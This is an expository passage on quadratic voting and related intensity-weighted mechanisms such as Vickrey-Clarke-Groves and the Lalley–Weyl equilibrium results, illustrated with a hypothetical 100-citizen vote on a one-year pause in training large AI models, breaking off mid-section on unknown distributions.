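# Quadratic voting and other intensity-weighted mechanisms for deciding how fast AI should advance

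## Why a majority vote can miss what people would pay

Intensity-weighted voting methods let people who care more about a question have more say over it. In quadratic voting, for example, a person can buy extra votes at a total price proportional to the square of the number bought. Other methods give each voter a stock of votes to spread over several questions, or let voters trade votes with one another. Under majority rule, by contrast, each person has one vote and the option with more voters wins.

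The two approaches might lead to different decisions about the pace of AI, meaning how fast a society lets the most capable artificial intelligence systems improve. Citizens could vote yes or no on a proposal, such as halting the training of the largest AI models (the stage at which they learn from data) for a year, or they could vote on a number, such as how many years of delay to impose. Either way, some people would care a great deal and others hardly at all, but a majority vote records only which side each person is on.

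Intensity of preference is how much a person cares which outcome the group chooses. Two neighbours may both oppose a new road, but the one whose bedroom window it would run past may care much more than the one who finds it vaguely wasteful. Economists usually express this difference as willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get the preferred outcome instead of the other one. Willingness to pay also depends on how rich a person is, which is a serious objection to using it as a measure, but it puts everyone's stakes in a single unit that can be added up. A choice has utilitarian efficiency when it selects the option with the larger total value to everyone affected. If value is measured in money, that is the option with the larger total willingness to pay.

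Majority rule can fail this test by a wide margin. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a town voting on a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each and 11,000 residents would pay $2 each to avoid. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. (The two had co-founded a company to commercialise quadratic voting, so they had a stake in the cure, but the arithmetic of the complaint does not depend on that.)

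Majority rule still has a strong claim to be the default. For a choice between two options, Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, credit it with treating all voters alike, favouring neither option, following shifts in opinion accurately and giving nobody a reason to lie. The one drawback they find is that the intensity of voters' preferences has no effect on the result. Kenneth May proved in 1952, as Balinski and Laraki (2017) restate it in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that satisfies six simple conditions. The first condition excludes intensity by limiting a voter's input to a preference for one candidate or indifference between them. May conceded in a footnote that "the realism of this condition may be questioned."

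### The pause proposal

Suppose 100 citizens vote on a one-year pause in training the largest AI models. Sixty voters on one side would each pay $100 to win, and the forty on the other side would each pay $250. The sixty win under majority rule, even though they would pay $6,000 in total and the forty would pay $10,000.

We can write each person's stake as a signed number, positive for the majority's option and negative for the minority's. The sum is then $6,000 minus $10,000, or −$4,000, and the mean over 100 people is −$40, which favors the minority's option. But when the stakes are ranked from −$250 to +$100, the median is +$100, which favors the majority's. A majority vote picks the option the median voter prefers, while utilitarian efficiency depends on the mean, so in this case the vote picks the less efficient option.

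The argument so far holds whichever side wants the pause. The forty might be people who think the next generation of models could do grave harm and would pay a good deal for a year's delay. They could equally be people who expect a treatment or a livelihood from faster progress and would pay a good deal to avoid that delay.

| Who the forty are | What the sixty want | Majority rule gives | Larger total willingness to pay |
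|---|---|---|---|
| The worried | No pause | No pause | Pause |
| The eager | Pause | Pause | No pause |

In the first case, majority rule lets AI advance faster than citizens' total willingness to pay would justify, and in the second, more slowly. Nobody can tell from a vote count which case a real electorate is in, or whether it is in either. So neither supporters nor opponents of a pause have reason to assume that weighting votes by intensity would help their side.

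One reason to prefer the outcome with the larger total value is that the minority gains enough from it to make everybody better off. If each of the forty paid $200, the $8,000 would give each of the sixty about $133, more than the $100 that their preferred outcome is worth to them, and each of the forty would still come out $50 ahead. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, make the general point with a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter, who could both gain if the opponent could compensate the supporter. But an ordinary referendum does not provide for such a payment, and utilitarian efficiency does not require one. The forty could get their way and the sixty could lose $100 each.

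Casella and Gelman offer another answer, which does not need compensation. They judge a voting rule from a constitutional stage, before anyone knows which side of a question they will be on. A citizen at that stage would have a 60 percent chance of holding a $100 stake with the majority and a 40 percent chance of holding a $250 stake with the minority. A rule that lets the majority win is worth $60 to her in expectation, and one that lets the minority win is worth $100. If she goes by expected value alone, she picks the second rule, and her expected gain from doing so is $40, the same as the mean in the vote itself.

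The argument assumes that the two sides' stakes can be compared. Casella and Gelman acknowledge this and ask on what basis one side of a single referendum can claim to care more on average than the other. The comparison needs a common reference from outside the question. They look at several proposals together, so that a person's stake in one counts relative to that person's stakes in the rest. The pause proposal uses dollars as the reference instead, so it has any flaws that dollars have as a measure of stakes.

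### When the median and the mean agree

In *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943), the economist Howard Bowen worked out how votes relate to willingness to pay. He wanted to know when a vote would lead a community to buy the right amount of what he called social goods, such as street lighting, which everyone shares and markets supply badly.

He supposes that n people split the cost of the good equally. If one more unit costs c, each person pays c/n for it, and a voter wants that unit as long as it is worth more than c/n to her. If each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, majority voting settles on the median voter's favourite, a result that Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, credit to Bowen among others. Buying therefore stops where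 one more unit is worth exactly c/n to the median voter. Efficiency, however, requires buying until the values that all n people put on one more unit add up to c, which means that their average is c/n. The two stopping points coincide if the median value equals the mean, as it does when values are distributed symmetrically.

Five households vote on whether to add a street lamp that costs $25, or $5 each. If they value it at $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10, both the median and the mean are $6. The lamp wins by three votes to two, and it should, because its total value of $30 exceeds its cost. If the values are instead $1, $2, $3, $4 and $20, the total is still $30 and the mean is still $6, but the median falls to $3 and the lamp loses by four votes to one.

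Skew of this kind is common because incomes are skewed. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom, 1981) generalised Bowen's theorem and pointed out that majority voting can miss the efficient amount when incomes are skewed, even if everyone has identical tastes and pays an equal share of the tax. Bergstrom would keep the majority vote but set each person's tax share according to income and other observable characteristics, so that the amount the majority chooses is also efficient. That could work for parks, since income and family size help predict how much a household wants them. It is much less clear what a tax office could observe to predict how much someone cares about a pause in AI training.

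In a yes-or-no vote the condition is looser, because the median and the mean need only fall on the same side of zero. If the two camps care equally on average, the larger camp has the larger total and majority rule gets the answer right. Casella and Gelman show that if supporters and opponents have the same distribution of stakes, the gain per person from giving weight to intensity shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. The case for a new voting rule on AI therefore depends on a lasting difference between the stakes of the worried and those of the eager, since chance differences between individuals would average out in a national vote.

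The closer the vote, the smaller the asymmetry needs to be. In a 60–40 split, each member of the minority has to care more than one and a half times as much as each member of the majority, which means more than $150 in the pause proposal. In a 51–49 split, caring about 4 percent more is enough. Close votes may well be the most common. Casella and Gelman cite John Matsusaka's study of more than 800 California ballot propositions between 1912 and 1989, in which the electorate was typically evenly divided.

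### Dahl's problem of intensity

Political theorists also recognized this difficulty, which Robert Dahl called the problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In a passage that Balinski and Laraki quote, he suggested that a modern James Madison might want institutions to stop a "relatively apathetic majority from cramming its policy down the throats" of an intense minority. Dahl's concern was partly ethical and partly about whether a political order can survive. The political scientist Seth Hill recounts that Dahl traced the American Civil War to intense preferences over what should be done with the western lands.

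Dahl demands that an intense minority be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, but only when the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. If the forty would each pay $120 for their side of the pause proposal and the sixty would each pay $100 for theirs, the forty care more but should still lose, by $4,800 to $6,000. Balinski and Laraki complain that Dahl never said how large his majority and minority were supposed to be, although the sizes matter. If we compare total willingness to pay, the minority should win when the ratio of its average stake to the majority's is greater than the ratio of the majority's size to its own.

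Familiar protections for minorities don't solve this problem, because they ignore how much each voter cares. If a pause needs two-thirds of the vote and the forty are the eager voters, the rule protects them, since sixty votes are too few to impose a pause. But it would protect them just as well if they cared only $2 each. If the forty are the worried voters, the rule does nothing for them, because they are the ones asking for a change. Dahl looked at judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate and found that neither solved the problem.

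Some theorists doubted that the problem arises much in practice. Henry Mayo granted in 1960 that it would offend common sense and fair play for a bare, lukewarm majority to overrule a passionate minority of nearly the same size. But he called those terms artificial and thought such a situation would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. Kendall and Carey (1968), who report his view in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the people do not much mind, but a tired Mr. Smith cares enormously, and Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find it obvious that he should have his way. They would not accept that strong preferences deserve to win just because they are strong. Measuring willingness to pay only partly answers their objection. What a person would sacrifice for an outcome is a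 better test than how worked up he is, but people will sometimes sacrifice a great deal for a bad reason.

### Why asking does not work

Ballots leave out how much people care, and one possible fix is to ask them. Regulators sometimes do something similar with contingent valuation surveys, in which people state what they would pay for a benefit that no market sells, such as clean air or a clear view. Posner and Weyl object that these surveys give people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who would pay $10 for a project, and who knows that nobody will collect, might as well say $20 or $100, because the larger figure counts for more and costs the same. They also judge from the evidence that such surveys are of little value.

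In the pause proposal, the sixty would have reason to claim $1,000 each, raising their total from $6,000 to $60,000. The forty could respond by claiming $10,000 each. Neither side would have reason to stop at any figure, so nobody could infer the real totals from the final ones.

A cap on the answers stops the escalation but brings back the original problem. Suppose every citizen rates the importance of winning from 0 to 10, with one point for each $25 they would truly pay. If everyone answers honestly, each of the sixty writes 4 and each of the forty writes 10, so the forty win by 400 points to 240. But each of the sixty can help their own side by writing 10 instead. Once they all do so, the sixty win by 600 to 400, as they would under majority rule. Balinski and Laraki make the same criticism of all methods that add up scores: any voter who has not already given the highest or lowest mark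 can move the average by exaggerating. When they analysed the marks from a figure skating competition, they found that each of the nine judges, acting alone, could have obtained their preferred order of finish by changing their scores.

Ancient Spartan assemblies voted by shouting, and men shut in a nearby building, where they could hear the crowd but not see it, judged which shout was louder. Posner and Weyl point out that this let an intense minority outshout a half-hearted majority. Anyone could shout insincerely, but they suggest that shouting in public may have restrained people, since neighbours could see who was faking; a secret ballot removes that restraint.

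Outsiders can try to estimate the stakes without asking voters, but the estimates tend to be fragile. Posner and Weyl attempt this for Proposition 8, the measure banning same-sex marriage that Californians passed in 2008 by 52 percent to 48. They suppose that a same-sex couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry, partly because an average wedding costs $25,000, and that a single gay or lesbian voter would pay $20,000 for the option. These figures give a total of $57 billion against the measure. To outweigh it, the surplus of heterosexual supporters over heterosexual opponents would have had to value the ban at $18,750 each, which Posner and Weyl find hard to believe. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on assumed prices that no voter confirmed. A similar estimate for a pause in AI training would have even less evidence behind it, because people buy nothing as closely related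 to a pause as a wedding is to a marriage.

In ordinary life, people have to give something up to get what they want, which keeps them honest about how strongly they want it. Casella and Gelman borrow this idea from markets, where a shopper who spends more on one thing has less for the rest, and propose giving voters a budget too. Politics already has rough versions of this. After the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities of Americans supported new regulation of firearms, but none passed Congress. Hill (2022) finds that an intense minority appears to have shown the strength of its opposition through political action that required sacrifice. Legislators had reason to take that more seriously than an answer to a pollster, although such action is easier for people with time and organisation behind them. To register intensity, a ballot has to require a sacrifice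 too. The more influence a voter wants over the pause, the more she must give up of something she values, whether money or influence over some other question.

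## How quadratic voting works

In quadratic voting, each citizen buys as many votes as she likes for the side she prefers and pays the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. She can also buy a fraction of a vote, such as half a vote for 25 cents. The side with more votes wins.

The organiser then returns all the revenue, splitting each citizen's payment equally among the others. In a group of 100, a payment of $9.90 becomes 10 cents for each of the other 99. Nobody gets back any of her own payment, since that would lower the real price of her votes. Her refund depends only on what other people paid, so it gives her no reason to buy more votes or fewer. The money stays within the group, whereas the weeks that people spend campaigning can't be recovered.

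### How many votes a citizen buys

A citizen compares the cost of her next vote with what it is worth to her. The first vote costs $1, the second $3, the third $5 and the fourth $7. If she can buy fractions of a vote, the marginal price at v votes is 2v dollars per vote, which is the derivative of the total cost, v².

What the next vote is worth depends on her stake and on her pivotality, the change in the probability of an outcome that one more vote brings about. Call the stake u and the pivotality q. A vote that adds q to her side's chance of winning something worth u dollars is worth qu dollars to her, if she goes by expected value. She keeps buying as long as qu is more than 2v, and stops where

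2v = qu, so v = qu/2.

If everyone has the same q, a citizen who cares two and a half times as much as her neighbour buys two and a half times as many votes. Each side's votes then add up to q/2 times its total willingness to pay, so the side willing to pay more in total wins.

In the pause proposal, suppose that each extra vote adds 2 percentage points to its buyer's chance of winning.

| | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty |
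|---|---|---|
| Stake (u) | $100 | $250 |
| Worth of one more vote (qu) | $2 | $5 |
| Votes bought (qu/2) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Payment | $1 | $6.25 |
| Refund from the others' payments | $3.12 | $3.07 |
| Votes for the whole side | 60 | 100 |

The forty win by 100 votes to 60, the same ratio as their $10,000 to the other side's $6,000. The forty pay $250 in total and the sixty pay $60, so the revenue is $310. After the refunds, each of the forty is $3.18 poorer and each of the sixty is $2.12 richer.

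Under quadratic voting, unlike in a survey, exaggerating costs money. If one of the sixty voted as if her stake were $1,000, she would buy ten votes for $100. Those votes would raise her side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth only $20 to her.

In the pause proposal, the refund does not make up for losing, because each of the sixty gives up a victory worth $100 and gets $2.12. Goeree and Zhang (2017), in *One man, one bid*, study a mechanism with the same squared cost and refund. They find that it moves money from those who gain from the outcome to those who lose. They also find that everyone is better off than under majority voting, but they assume that neither option is favoured in advance.

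The 2 percentage points are an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. If all 100 citizens knew that the count would be 100 to 60, one more vote would change nothing and q would be zero. q is above zero only because people are uncertain how others will vote, and it also depends on how many votes they all buy. Its size does not affect who wins. At a tenth of the assumed value, each of the sixty would buy a tenth of a vote for a cent, and each of the forty would buy a quarter of a vote for about 6 cents. The forty would still win, by 10 votes to 6.

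But q does have to be the same for everybody. If the sixty believed a vote was worth 4 points and the forty believed it was worth 2, the sixty would buy two votes each and win by 120 to 100. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) shows that q is not exactly equal even among perfectly rational voters, though in a large electorate it is nearly equal for almost all of them.

### Why the price is a square

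Many other prices would also make each extra vote cost more than the last. Suppose v votes cost v to the power k. The next bit of a vote then costs k times v to the power k − 1, and a citizen stops buying where

v = (qu/k)^(1/(k−1)).

Her votes therefore grow with her stake raised to the power 1/(k − 1). This exponent equals 1, making her votes proportional to her stake, only when k is 2. With a smaller k, people with large stakes buy more than a proportional share of votes, and with a larger k they buy less.

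The forty win on the pause proposal under both a square and a cube, so that proposal alone does not show how the two differ. The table below varies the forty's stake and shows how many votes they cast in total for every 60 that the sixty cast.

| Price of v votes | Forty with $140 each | Forty with $200 each | Forty with $250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 78 | 160 | 250 |
| v squared | 56 | 80 | 100 |
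| v cubed | 47 | 57 | 63 |
| v to the power 4 | 45 | 50 | 54 |
| One person, one vote | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If each of the forty would pay $140, their total is $5,600, so they should lose to the other side's $6,000, but they win if the power is 1.5. If each would pay $200, their total is $8,000 and they should win, but they lose under the cube. The square gives the right result in all three cases because its row shows the forty's total willingness to pay, scaled so that the sixty's total is 60.

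As the power falls towards 1, the price of each vote becomes nearly constant and small differences in stakes produce huge differences in votes. With a power of 1.01, a citizen whose stake is $260 buys about 50 times as many votes as one whose stake is $250, so she can outvote 39 such people on her own. A constant price therefore lets whoever cares most, or can pay most, decide. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, connect this to the familiar fear that trade in votes would let the most intense special interest capture politics. At the other extreme, a very high power makes anything up to one vote almost free and anything beyond it prohibitively expensive, so everyone buys about one vote and the result is again majority rule.

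Let c(v) be any price for v votes, not necessarily a power of v. A citizen stops buying votes when the marginal cost, c′(v), equals qu. For votes to be proportional to stakes, c′(v) must therefore be proportional to v at every level of v. Only a multiple of v², plus a constant, has that property, and the constant must be zero if casting no votes is free. The choice of multiple doesn't change the outcome, because at 5v² everyone would buy a fifth as many votes as at v² and the same side would win.

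Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980), in *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, asked how much influence people should get for the points they spend to move the amount of a public good up or down. They proved that essentially only the square root of the points works, which is the same rule stated in reverse. Making influence proportional to points failed in their setting too, because a person would usually put all her points on the one good where they did most for her, and the organiser would learn nothing else about her preferences.

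Lalley and Weyl turned the argument into a theorem for yes-or-no votes. They call a price robustly optimal if the option with the larger total value wins under it for every number of voters, every list of stakes and every positive q. They prove that a price is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic. The proof assumes that all voters share the same q and treat it as fixed, as shoppers treat supermarket prices. It does not show that real voters meet these assumptions.

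*Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2021) shows which decision rule each of the other prices produces in a large society. The only feature of the price that matters is its elasticity near zero, which is roughly the percentage by which the bill rises when someone who holds very few votes buys 1 percent more. With an elasticity of κ, the winner is the side with the larger sum of willingnesses to pay, each raised to the power 1/(κ − 1). When v votes cost v to the power k, the elasticity is k, so this result agrees with the formula above. In the paper's example, a quarter of the people would pay ten times as much as each of the rest, and the quarter wins as long as κ is below about 3.1. In the pause proposal, the threshold is about 3.3.

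In a large electorate, one vote hardly changes the odds, so people buy very little and only the price of very small purchases matters. This makes the case for an exact square weaker than Lalley and Weyl's theorem suggests. A price of v² + v³ for v votes would also work in a large enough society, since someone who buys a hundredth of a vote pays only 1 percent more than under the square. The theorem excludes that price because it requires the right answer even when one vote changes the odds enough for people to buy many. Eguia and Xefteris test another alternative, a price built from cosines and logarithms, in a population where about a quarter have stakes ten times as large as the rest. With 10,000 voters or more, that price selects the efficient option more than 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the square and less than 0.01 percent for majority rule.

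Their result also means that the choice of pricing rule depends partly on values. Charging the square of the number of votes suits a society that wants the decision to go to the side with the larger total willingness to pay. A society that wanted to give more weight to the number of supporters and less to their intensity could charge the cube, under which a voter's stake counts only by its square root.

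### Paying for the loss to others

Economists already had a rule that rewards people for honestly reporting their willingness to pay. Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that no such rule was possible for public goods, because anyone could "snatch some selfish benefit" by misreporting. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces how others showed he was wrong. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders in a sealed auction have reason to bid their true values if the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. Edward Clarke extended the principle to public decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves then described the family of rules that includes Clarke's.

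In the resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report how much they would pay to get their preferred outcome, the side with the larger total wins, and each citizen pays the loss that her report imposes on everyone else. Suppose Ann would pay $70 to keep a tree, while her neighbours Bo and Cy would pay $30 and $20 to cut it down. The tree stays because $70 is more than their combined $50. Without Ann's report, the tree would have been cut down and Bo and Cy would have been $50 better off, so Ann pays $50. Bo and Cy pay nothing because neither of their reports changed the outcome.

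Ann cannot get the tree for less by understating its value to her. She pays $50 if she reports any figure above that, but if she reports less, she loses a tree that she values at $70 and could have had for $50. Exaggerating would not help her either. If the tree were worth only $45 to her, reporting $60 would make her pay $50 for it. She therefore does best by reporting her true value, whatever the others report. Quadratic voting lacks this property because the right number of votes to buy depends on a guess about q.

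Under this mechanism, the forty would win on the pause proposal. They are ahead by $4,000, so no single report changes the outcome and nobody pays anything. Governments do not decide public questions this way, however. Lalley and Weyl observe that practitioners have used the inventions of this branch of economics mainly in narrow settings, such as auctions of radio spectrum and internet advertising.

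Returning the revenue to voters can give them a reason to lie. If the organiser gave Ann's $50 to her neighbours, Bo could report $45 instead of $30. The tree would still stay, by $70 to $65, but Ann's bill would rise to $65 and Bo's half of it from $25 to $32.50. Martin Bailey suggested in 1997 that each citizen should instead receive a share of what the organiser would have collected in that citizen's absence. This removes the reason to lie, but the refunds generally don't quite add up to the revenue. Tideman and Plassmann explain why no variant can fully escape this problem. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that Groves's family contains every efficient rule under which honesty is always the best policy, and Walker proved in 1980 that no such rule can guarantee a balanced budget.

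Collusion is a more serious weakness. Two of the sixty could agree to report $5,000 each instead of $100. This would raise their side's total from $6,000 to $15,800 and overturn the result, since the forty's total is $10,000. If the organiser ignored either one's report, the total would still be $10,800, so neither report changes the outcome alone and neither person pays anything. Under quadratic voting, with everyone else's votes as before, the same two would each have to buy more than 21 votes, for over $441, to win something worth $100 to each of them.

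The plan is risky because if one of the two backs out and reports $100, the other decides the vote alone with her $5,000 report and owes $4,100. Such bills are also a problem for honest voters, who cannot predict what they will owe. Lalley and Weyl add that payments this large and uncertain could not easily be made in an artificial currency, which ties the mechanism to real money and may make it unfair where wealth is unequal. They were promoting a rival mechanism, but Vickrey himself had warned that his scheme would usually be impractical.

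### From Vickrey to the squared price

Both problems arise because one citizen's payment depends on what the others report. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed charging each citizen the loss her report was expected to impose on others, instead of the loss it actually imposed. Tideman and Plassmann show that the square in quadratic voting comes from this expected loss.

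One of the sixty, who reports her $100, changes the outcome only if her side would otherwise have lost by less than $100. If the chance of that is 2 percent and every margin between zero and $100 is equally likely, the others lose an average of $50 when she changes the outcome, so the expected loss is 2 percent of $50, or $1. One of the forty, who reports $250, has a 5 percent chance of changing the outcome and imposes an average loss of $125 when she does, for an expected loss of $6.25. These expected losses equal the payments in the first table. Doubling a report doubles both the chance of changing the outcome and the average loss when that happens, so the expected loss quadruples.

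A citizen's payment now depends only on her own report, so the organiser can return all the revenue to the others without distorting anyone's incentives. However, honesty was previously the best policy whatever other people did, and now it is best only if people's expectations about one another are right. The organiser also has to know those expectations to set the charge.

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard had already used a squared charge in 1977 to decide how much of a public good to provide, assuming that people knew one another's preferences. Lalley and Weyl, in their paper on equilibria, say they know of no earlier proposal to use quadratic prices for collective decisions. Hylland and Zeckhauser followed with their square-root rule for points and gave the first version of the argument that only a quadratic price works.

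The rule for yes-or-no votes came a generation later, in two 2012 papers. Weyl proposed it in a working paper, *Quadratic vote buying*, after finding the Hylland-Zeckhauser argument independently. He conjectured that the rule's decisions would become efficient as the electorate grew, and he and Lalley later worked out the proof. In July, Goeree and Zhang (2012) proposed their own mechanism with quadratic costs in *Electoral Design*.

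The two proposals differ in what the organiser and the voters need to know. In Goeree and Zhang's version, as Tideman and Plassmann present it, a citizen states a dollar value X and pays X²/(4σ√(πn)), where σ measures how widely values vary and n is the number of voters on either side. If the formula fits the electorate, she does best by stating her true value, but the organiser needs to know n and σ beforehand. Under Weyl's rule, the organiser charges v² for any electorate. Citizens then state a fraction of their true value, q/2, and the result is still efficient if the fraction is the same for all of them. The organiser doesn't have to estimate anything, but every voter has to estimate q, and their estimates have to roughly agree.

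## When quadratic voting is provably efficient

If every citizen has the same pivotality q, the side with the larger total willingness to pay wins under quadratic voting. But q depends on how likely a tie is, which depends on how many votes people buy, which depends on q. In their paper on the equilibria that result, Lalley and Weyl proved that the outcome in a very large electorate is almost always efficient, provided that several premises hold.

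### The premises

Their model has N citizens choosing between two options.

- Citizens pay for votes in money. A dollar matters equally to all of them, nobody runs short of dollars, and everyone goes by expected value.
- Each citizen's stake is a separate random draw from the same distribution, with positive stakes favouring one option and negative stakes the other. She knows her own stake, and nothing that other people know would change it.
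- Everybody knows the distribution. They know what share of citizens would pay more than $200 for a pause, for example, but not which citizens.
- Stakes have an upper limit on each side, and stakes close to the limit do occur.
- The outcome is slightly smoothed. When the votes are nearly tied, the result slides from one option to the other instead of jumping. Lalley and Weyl adopted this mainly for mathematical convenience, though they point out that a recount can blur a close election in a similar way.
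- Citizens are in equilibrium. Everyone with a given stake buys the same number of votes, and nobody could do better by buying a different number.

Under these premises, Lalley and Weyl show that expected inefficiency, the share of attainable welfare lost, falls to zero as N grows. Let U be the sum of everybody's stakes, and let O be +1 if the positive side wins and −1 if the negative side wins. Then

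expected inefficiency = 1/2 − E[U × O] / (2 × E|U|),

where E is the average over all the electorates that the distribution could produce. The formula amounts to an error rate in which each mistake counts in proportion to its cost. If a town holds one vote in which the right answer is worth $10,000 more than the wrong one, and another in which it is worth $1,000 more, and gets only the smaller one wrong, its inefficiency is 1,000/11,000, or about 9 percent. A town that decided by tossing a coin would average 50 percent. On the pause proposal, majority rule scores 100 percent.

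### An evenly matched electorate

The theorem has two cases, depending on whether the average stake in the distribution is zero. If it is, neither option is the favourite in advance, and chance determines which side has more at stake in the actual electorate. Lalley and Weyl consider an average of exactly zero a special case but an important one, because candidates may change what they offer until the two sides roughly balance. The drafters of an AI pause might do the same by adjusting its length.

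In this case people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes, and the number each person buys shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4). To see why, suppose that everyone buys b votes per dollar of stake. The sum of N random stakes typically differs from zero by an amount proportional to √N, so the winning side's lead is proportional to b√N. The chance that one more vote changes the result is then proportional to 1/(b√N). Since b is half of that chance, b² is proportional to 1/√N, and b is proportional to N^(−1/4).

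With 10,000 citizens whose stakes have a standard deviation of $200, this reasoning implies that someone with a $250 stake buys about 0.8 of a vote for 62 cents. In an electorate sixteen times as large, she would buy about 0.4 of a vote.

The proportions are slightly off because a citizen who buys a lot of votes makes a tie less likely. She therefore has a lower q than others and buys somewhat fewer votes than her proportional share. Lalley and Weyl prove that this distortion becomes negligible compared with the random variation in citizens' stakes. They also conjecture that the inefficiency is close to the squared skewness of the stakes divided by 16N, so it shrinks as N grows and is larger when there is a small, intense minority on one side.

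Lalley and Weyl cite an example with that kind of skew from a 2015 draft by Weyl. He started with California's referendum on same-sex marriage and adjusted the number of other supporters until the average stake was zero. Expected inefficiency was about 4.5 percent with 101 voters and 0.0045 percent with 100,001, all of it because same-sex marriage lost too often. More exact computations gave figures two to three times smaller.

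### A clear favourite

If the average stake is not zero, people in a large electorate can be almost certain which side has more at stake. Nobody would pay for a vote if the result were certain, but voting would not collapse, because if nobody else bought votes, anyone could buy the result for a few dollars.

Lalley and Weyl show that the equilibrium lies between these extremes. In a larger version of the pause proposal, 10,000 citizens have stakes that vary smoothly. The average is still $40 in favour of the side that cares more, and nobody on the other side has a stake above $400. A citizen with a $400 stake would pay up to $400 to reverse the result, which is the price of 20 votes. The lead of the side that cares more must therefore settle near 20 votes, however large the electorate is. If the lead were much smaller, many people on the losing side would buy enough votes to reverse the result,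 and the lead would not last. If it were much larger, nobody would try, a tie would become practically impossible, and supporters of the leading side would have no reason to buy the votes that created it.

When 10,000 people together produce a lead of 20 votes, none of them buys much. Someone with a $250 stake buys an eightieth of a vote and pays about a sixtieth of a cent. Even that would be irrational without some chance of a close result, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that someone on the losing side buys enough votes to change the outcome. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. Her stake has to lie in a narrow range just below the upper limit, and the width of that range shrinks as 1/N², where N is the number of citizens. The chance that at least one citizen falls inside it is therefore of order 1/N. If an extremist exists, she buys about 20 votes on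 her own and the inefficient option wins.

Quadratic voting stays efficient because there is almost never such a person. Lalley and Weyl report a rough calculation by Weyl in which the expected inefficiency is about the largest possible stake on the losing side, divided by the average stake and then by N. In the example, that is 400/40 divided by 10,000, or 0.1 percent. With a million citizens, it would be 0.001 percent.

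### What is proved

Lalley and Weyl prove that expected inefficiency goes to zero in both cases and that almost everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to her stake. They also prove that extremists appear with a probability of order 1/N when there is a clear favourite and the smoothing is slight enough. They only conjecture that the same results hold if the outcome jumps at a tie, as it does in a real election, and if people with identical stakes behave differently from one another. They also conjecture that large electorates have essentially only one equilibrium.

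The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no guarantee for a group of 100. Weyl's approximate bounds on inefficiency are useless below about 50 voters. But when he computed equilibria for small groups directly, he found no example with inefficiency above 4 percent, while majority rule often did much worse.

A choice among pauses of zero, one or two years would violate the assumption that there are only two options. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) analyses a quadratic rule that Eguia and colleagues had proposed for such cases. Each citizen assigns votes to every option and pays in proportion to the sum of the squared votes. A lottery then picks the winner, with better odds for options that have more votes. The paper derives a bound on the rule's price of anarchy, which is the worst-case ratio of welfare in equilibrium to the best attainable welfare. But a lottery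 will sometimes pick an inferior option even if everyone votes as the theory predicts.

### Fat tails

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, relaxed other premises one at a time, using approximations instead of full proofs. He reported being at least 90 percent sure of the results he called claims and about 75 percent sure of those he called conjectures.

One of the premises he dropped was the upper limit on stakes. Large incomes and fortunes follow a Pareto tail, in which doubling the amount divides the number of people who have at least that much by a constant factor, equal to 2 to the power a for a tail with exponent a. With an exponent of 3, an eighth as many people have stakes above $2,000 as above $1,000.

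In such an electorate stakes have no upper limit, and anyone whose stake passes a certain threshold becomes an extremist. With an exponent of 3, the threshold grows in proportion to √N. The chance that a given citizen exceeds it is proportional to 1/N^(3/2), so the chance that any of the N citizens does is proportional to N times that, or 1/√N. For a general exponent a, inefficiency falls as N^(−(a − 1)/(a + 1)).

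| Tail of the stakes | Inefficiency falls as | To cut it tenfold, the electorate must grow |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 1/N | 10 times |
| Exponent 3 | N to the power −1/2 | 100 times |
| Exponent 2 | N to the power −1/3 | 1,000 times |
| Exponent 1.5 | N to the power −1/5 | 100,000 times |

Lalley and Weyl consider an exponent of 3 a reasonable approximation to incomes in the United States. On that assumption, inefficiency would still be several percent in an electorate of many thousands, but negligible in one of several million. Weyl estimates an inefficiency of 0.058 percent for the marriage referendum with California's whole electorate. So fat tails do little harm to a national vote if stakes are spread like incomes. If stakes are spread much more unequally, even a national electorate may be too small to make inefficiency negligible.

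### When nobody knows the distribution

If people know the distribution of stakes, they also know its average, so in a large electorate they know which option is efficient before anyone votes. Weyl concedes that this makes the problem of gathering information somewhat trivial. An organiser who knew the distribution could announce the efficient option without a vote, although Weyl objects that the organiser could easily abuse that power.

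He therefore considered electorates in which people are unsure of something that affects the whole distribution, such as how many citizens are on each side. Each citizen then treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think, so people who want a pause will give a somewhat higher estimate of its support than people who oppose it. Supporters of the option that looks likely to lose therefore tend to think the race is closer than the favourite's supporters do, and they buy more votes for each dollar they have at stake. David Myatt had identified this Bayesian underdog effect in a model of turnout.

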